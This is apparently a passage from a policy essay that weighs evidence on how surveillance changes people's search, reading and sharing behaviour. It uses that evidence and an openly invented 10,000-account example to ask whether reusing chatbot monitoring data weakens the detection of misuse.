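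$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t-t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $t_0$ is June 2013, and $D_t$ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. $\beta_2$ measures a sudden jump or fall, $\beta_3$ measures a change in the trend, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. Penney found a sudden fall of roughly 20% to 30%, depending on how it was calculated. Views had been rising before June and declined afterwards. Groups of less sensitive articles didn't show the same pattern.

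The comparison with other articles makes the result more convincing, but other explanations remain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger. Penney's counts also missed readers who were moving to Wikipedia's mobile site, though this should have affected the other articles too, perhaps not equally. Because the data covers anonymous readers worldwide, it can't show whether any particular person stopped reading out of fear.

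Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker reached a similar conclusion with a much smaller effect. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), they used Google Trends, a tool that shows how popular a search is, to follow 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, or to embarrass them in front of family and friends. Then they compared sensitive terms with others. In its simplest form, the calculation is

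$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}),$$

where $S$ is the average popularity of sensitive terms and $C$ that of the comparison terms. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all searches equally, such as the usual summer decline. Searches that might cause trouble with the government fell by a few percent. Outside the United States, personally sensitive searches fell too.

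Google Trends gives relative popularity, not the number of searches, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The raters may not have judged the terms as ordinary searchers would. Some people may also have switched to another search engine for the same searches. That is a flaw in the data for studying self-censorship, but it may be the most important outcome for safety monitoring, because the activity continues where the original company can't see it.

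Both studies concern governments, which can imprison people, so people might react less to a chatbot company's product team reading their chats. They might also react more, since they tell chatbots things they would never put in a search box. An experiment by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues (2014), *It's only a computer*, gives some reason to think so. An animated interviewer asked participants about their health, and the researchers told some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of revealing things about themselves and showed more sadness.

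Telling users that staff may read flagged chats could therefore make them more guarded, even if the company never reuses those chats. The experiment didn't test this directly, because its participants were in a laboratory and knew they were taking part in research. A provider could do so by giving a randomly chosen group of new users a clearer notice about human review, then comparing how often that group and other new users discussed health or money. It would have to analyse both groups' private chats, which some participants might reasonably dislike.

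### An illustration with 10,000 accounts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers. Its monitoring detects 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 lawful users, producing 80 correct flags and 99 false alarms. News that monitoring data is being reused then leads some people to move to unmonitored services, where the misusers among them continue as before.

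| Lawful users who leave | Misusers who leave | Misusers detected | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Misusers nobody detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80 | 99 | 45% | 20 |
| 20% | None | 80 | 79 | 50% | 20 |
| 20% | 20% | 64 | 79 | 45% | 36 |
| 5% | 50% | 40 | 94 | 30% | 60 |

If only lawful users leave, the provider loses customers but detects just as many misusers, and a larger share of its flags are correct. Detection suffers when misusers leave, and it suffers most in the last row, where they leave faster than everyone else. That case seems fairly likely because a fraudster has more to fear from monitoring than someone who wants a recipe, though this gives fraudsters a reason to leave even if the provider strictly limits reuse. To show that reuse makes detection worse, critics would need evidence that it drives away misusers who would otherwise have stayed.

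Losing lawful customers weakens detection more if criminals work through their accounts. Suppose that 30 of the 100 misusers are thieves using lawful customers' logins. If a fifth of the lawful customers leave, about six of the thieves leave with them, and the provider detects about 75 misusers instead of 80. This makes the loss of banks and hospitals more serious than their share of accounts would suggest, especially since Anthropic gave stolen logins as a reason for its rule.

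The same arithmetic can test whether a stricter storage rule is worth its unpopularity. If the rule raises the detection rate from $d_0$ to $d_1$, and a share $b$ of misusers leaves because of it, the provider catches more misusers only if

$$d_1(1-b) > d_0, \quad\text{or}\quad b < 1-\frac{d_0}{d_1}.$$

If storage raised detection from 60% to 80%, the rule would help as long as fewer than 25% of misusers left. Nobody outside Anthropic has published figures that would show whether its June rule met that condition. The calculation also assumes that all misuse is equally serious, but missing one attack on a hospital could matter more than detecting 50 spammers.

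Self-harm monitoring differs from other safety monitoring because it aims to find people who need help. If someone with suicidal thoughts stops mentioning them to a chatbot, or moves to one without safeguards, the provider can no longer detect that they are at risk. Even a small loss of trust among these users could do serious harm, although it would barely change the total number of accounts.

### People who keep using services they distrust

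People often keep using services they distrust. In Tran and colleagues' survey, many respondents had discussed their health with ChatGPT, although respondents on average doubted that their chats would stay private. In March 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's reported daily users still rose from 1.40 billion in December 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later.

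Some users changed their behaviour in ways the total does not show. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American Facebook users in 2018, 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones. Not all of them did so because of the scandal, and new users in other countries could easily have made up for those who left.

People are more likely to switch services when an alternative is free and easy to find. In January 2021 WhatsApp announced new terms, and many users believed that Facebook would start reading their private messages, although the terms didn't allow this and encryption prevented it. Telegram, a rival app, said it gained 25 million users in three days, and WhatsApp postponed the change by three months. Most of WhatsApp's roughly two billion users stayed, but the episode is good evidence that fear of reuse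 can make people switch before any reuse has happened.

Businesses that objected to Anthropic's rule could keep using older Claude models under zero data retention or buy from OpenAI. They also had lawyers who read the terms. The rule changed nothing for consumers, so their lack of protest doesn't show that they trusted Anthropic more. Many consumers may not have known that the company stored their chats.

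A person can also keep using the chatbot but share less with it. After reading about reuse, the bank employee might still ask for help with the phishing course but stop pasting in real complaints, which would protect the bank's customers. The same caution might lead a colleague to stop telling the chatbot about being threatened at home. Both accounts would remain active, so the provider couldn't see either change in its user figures.
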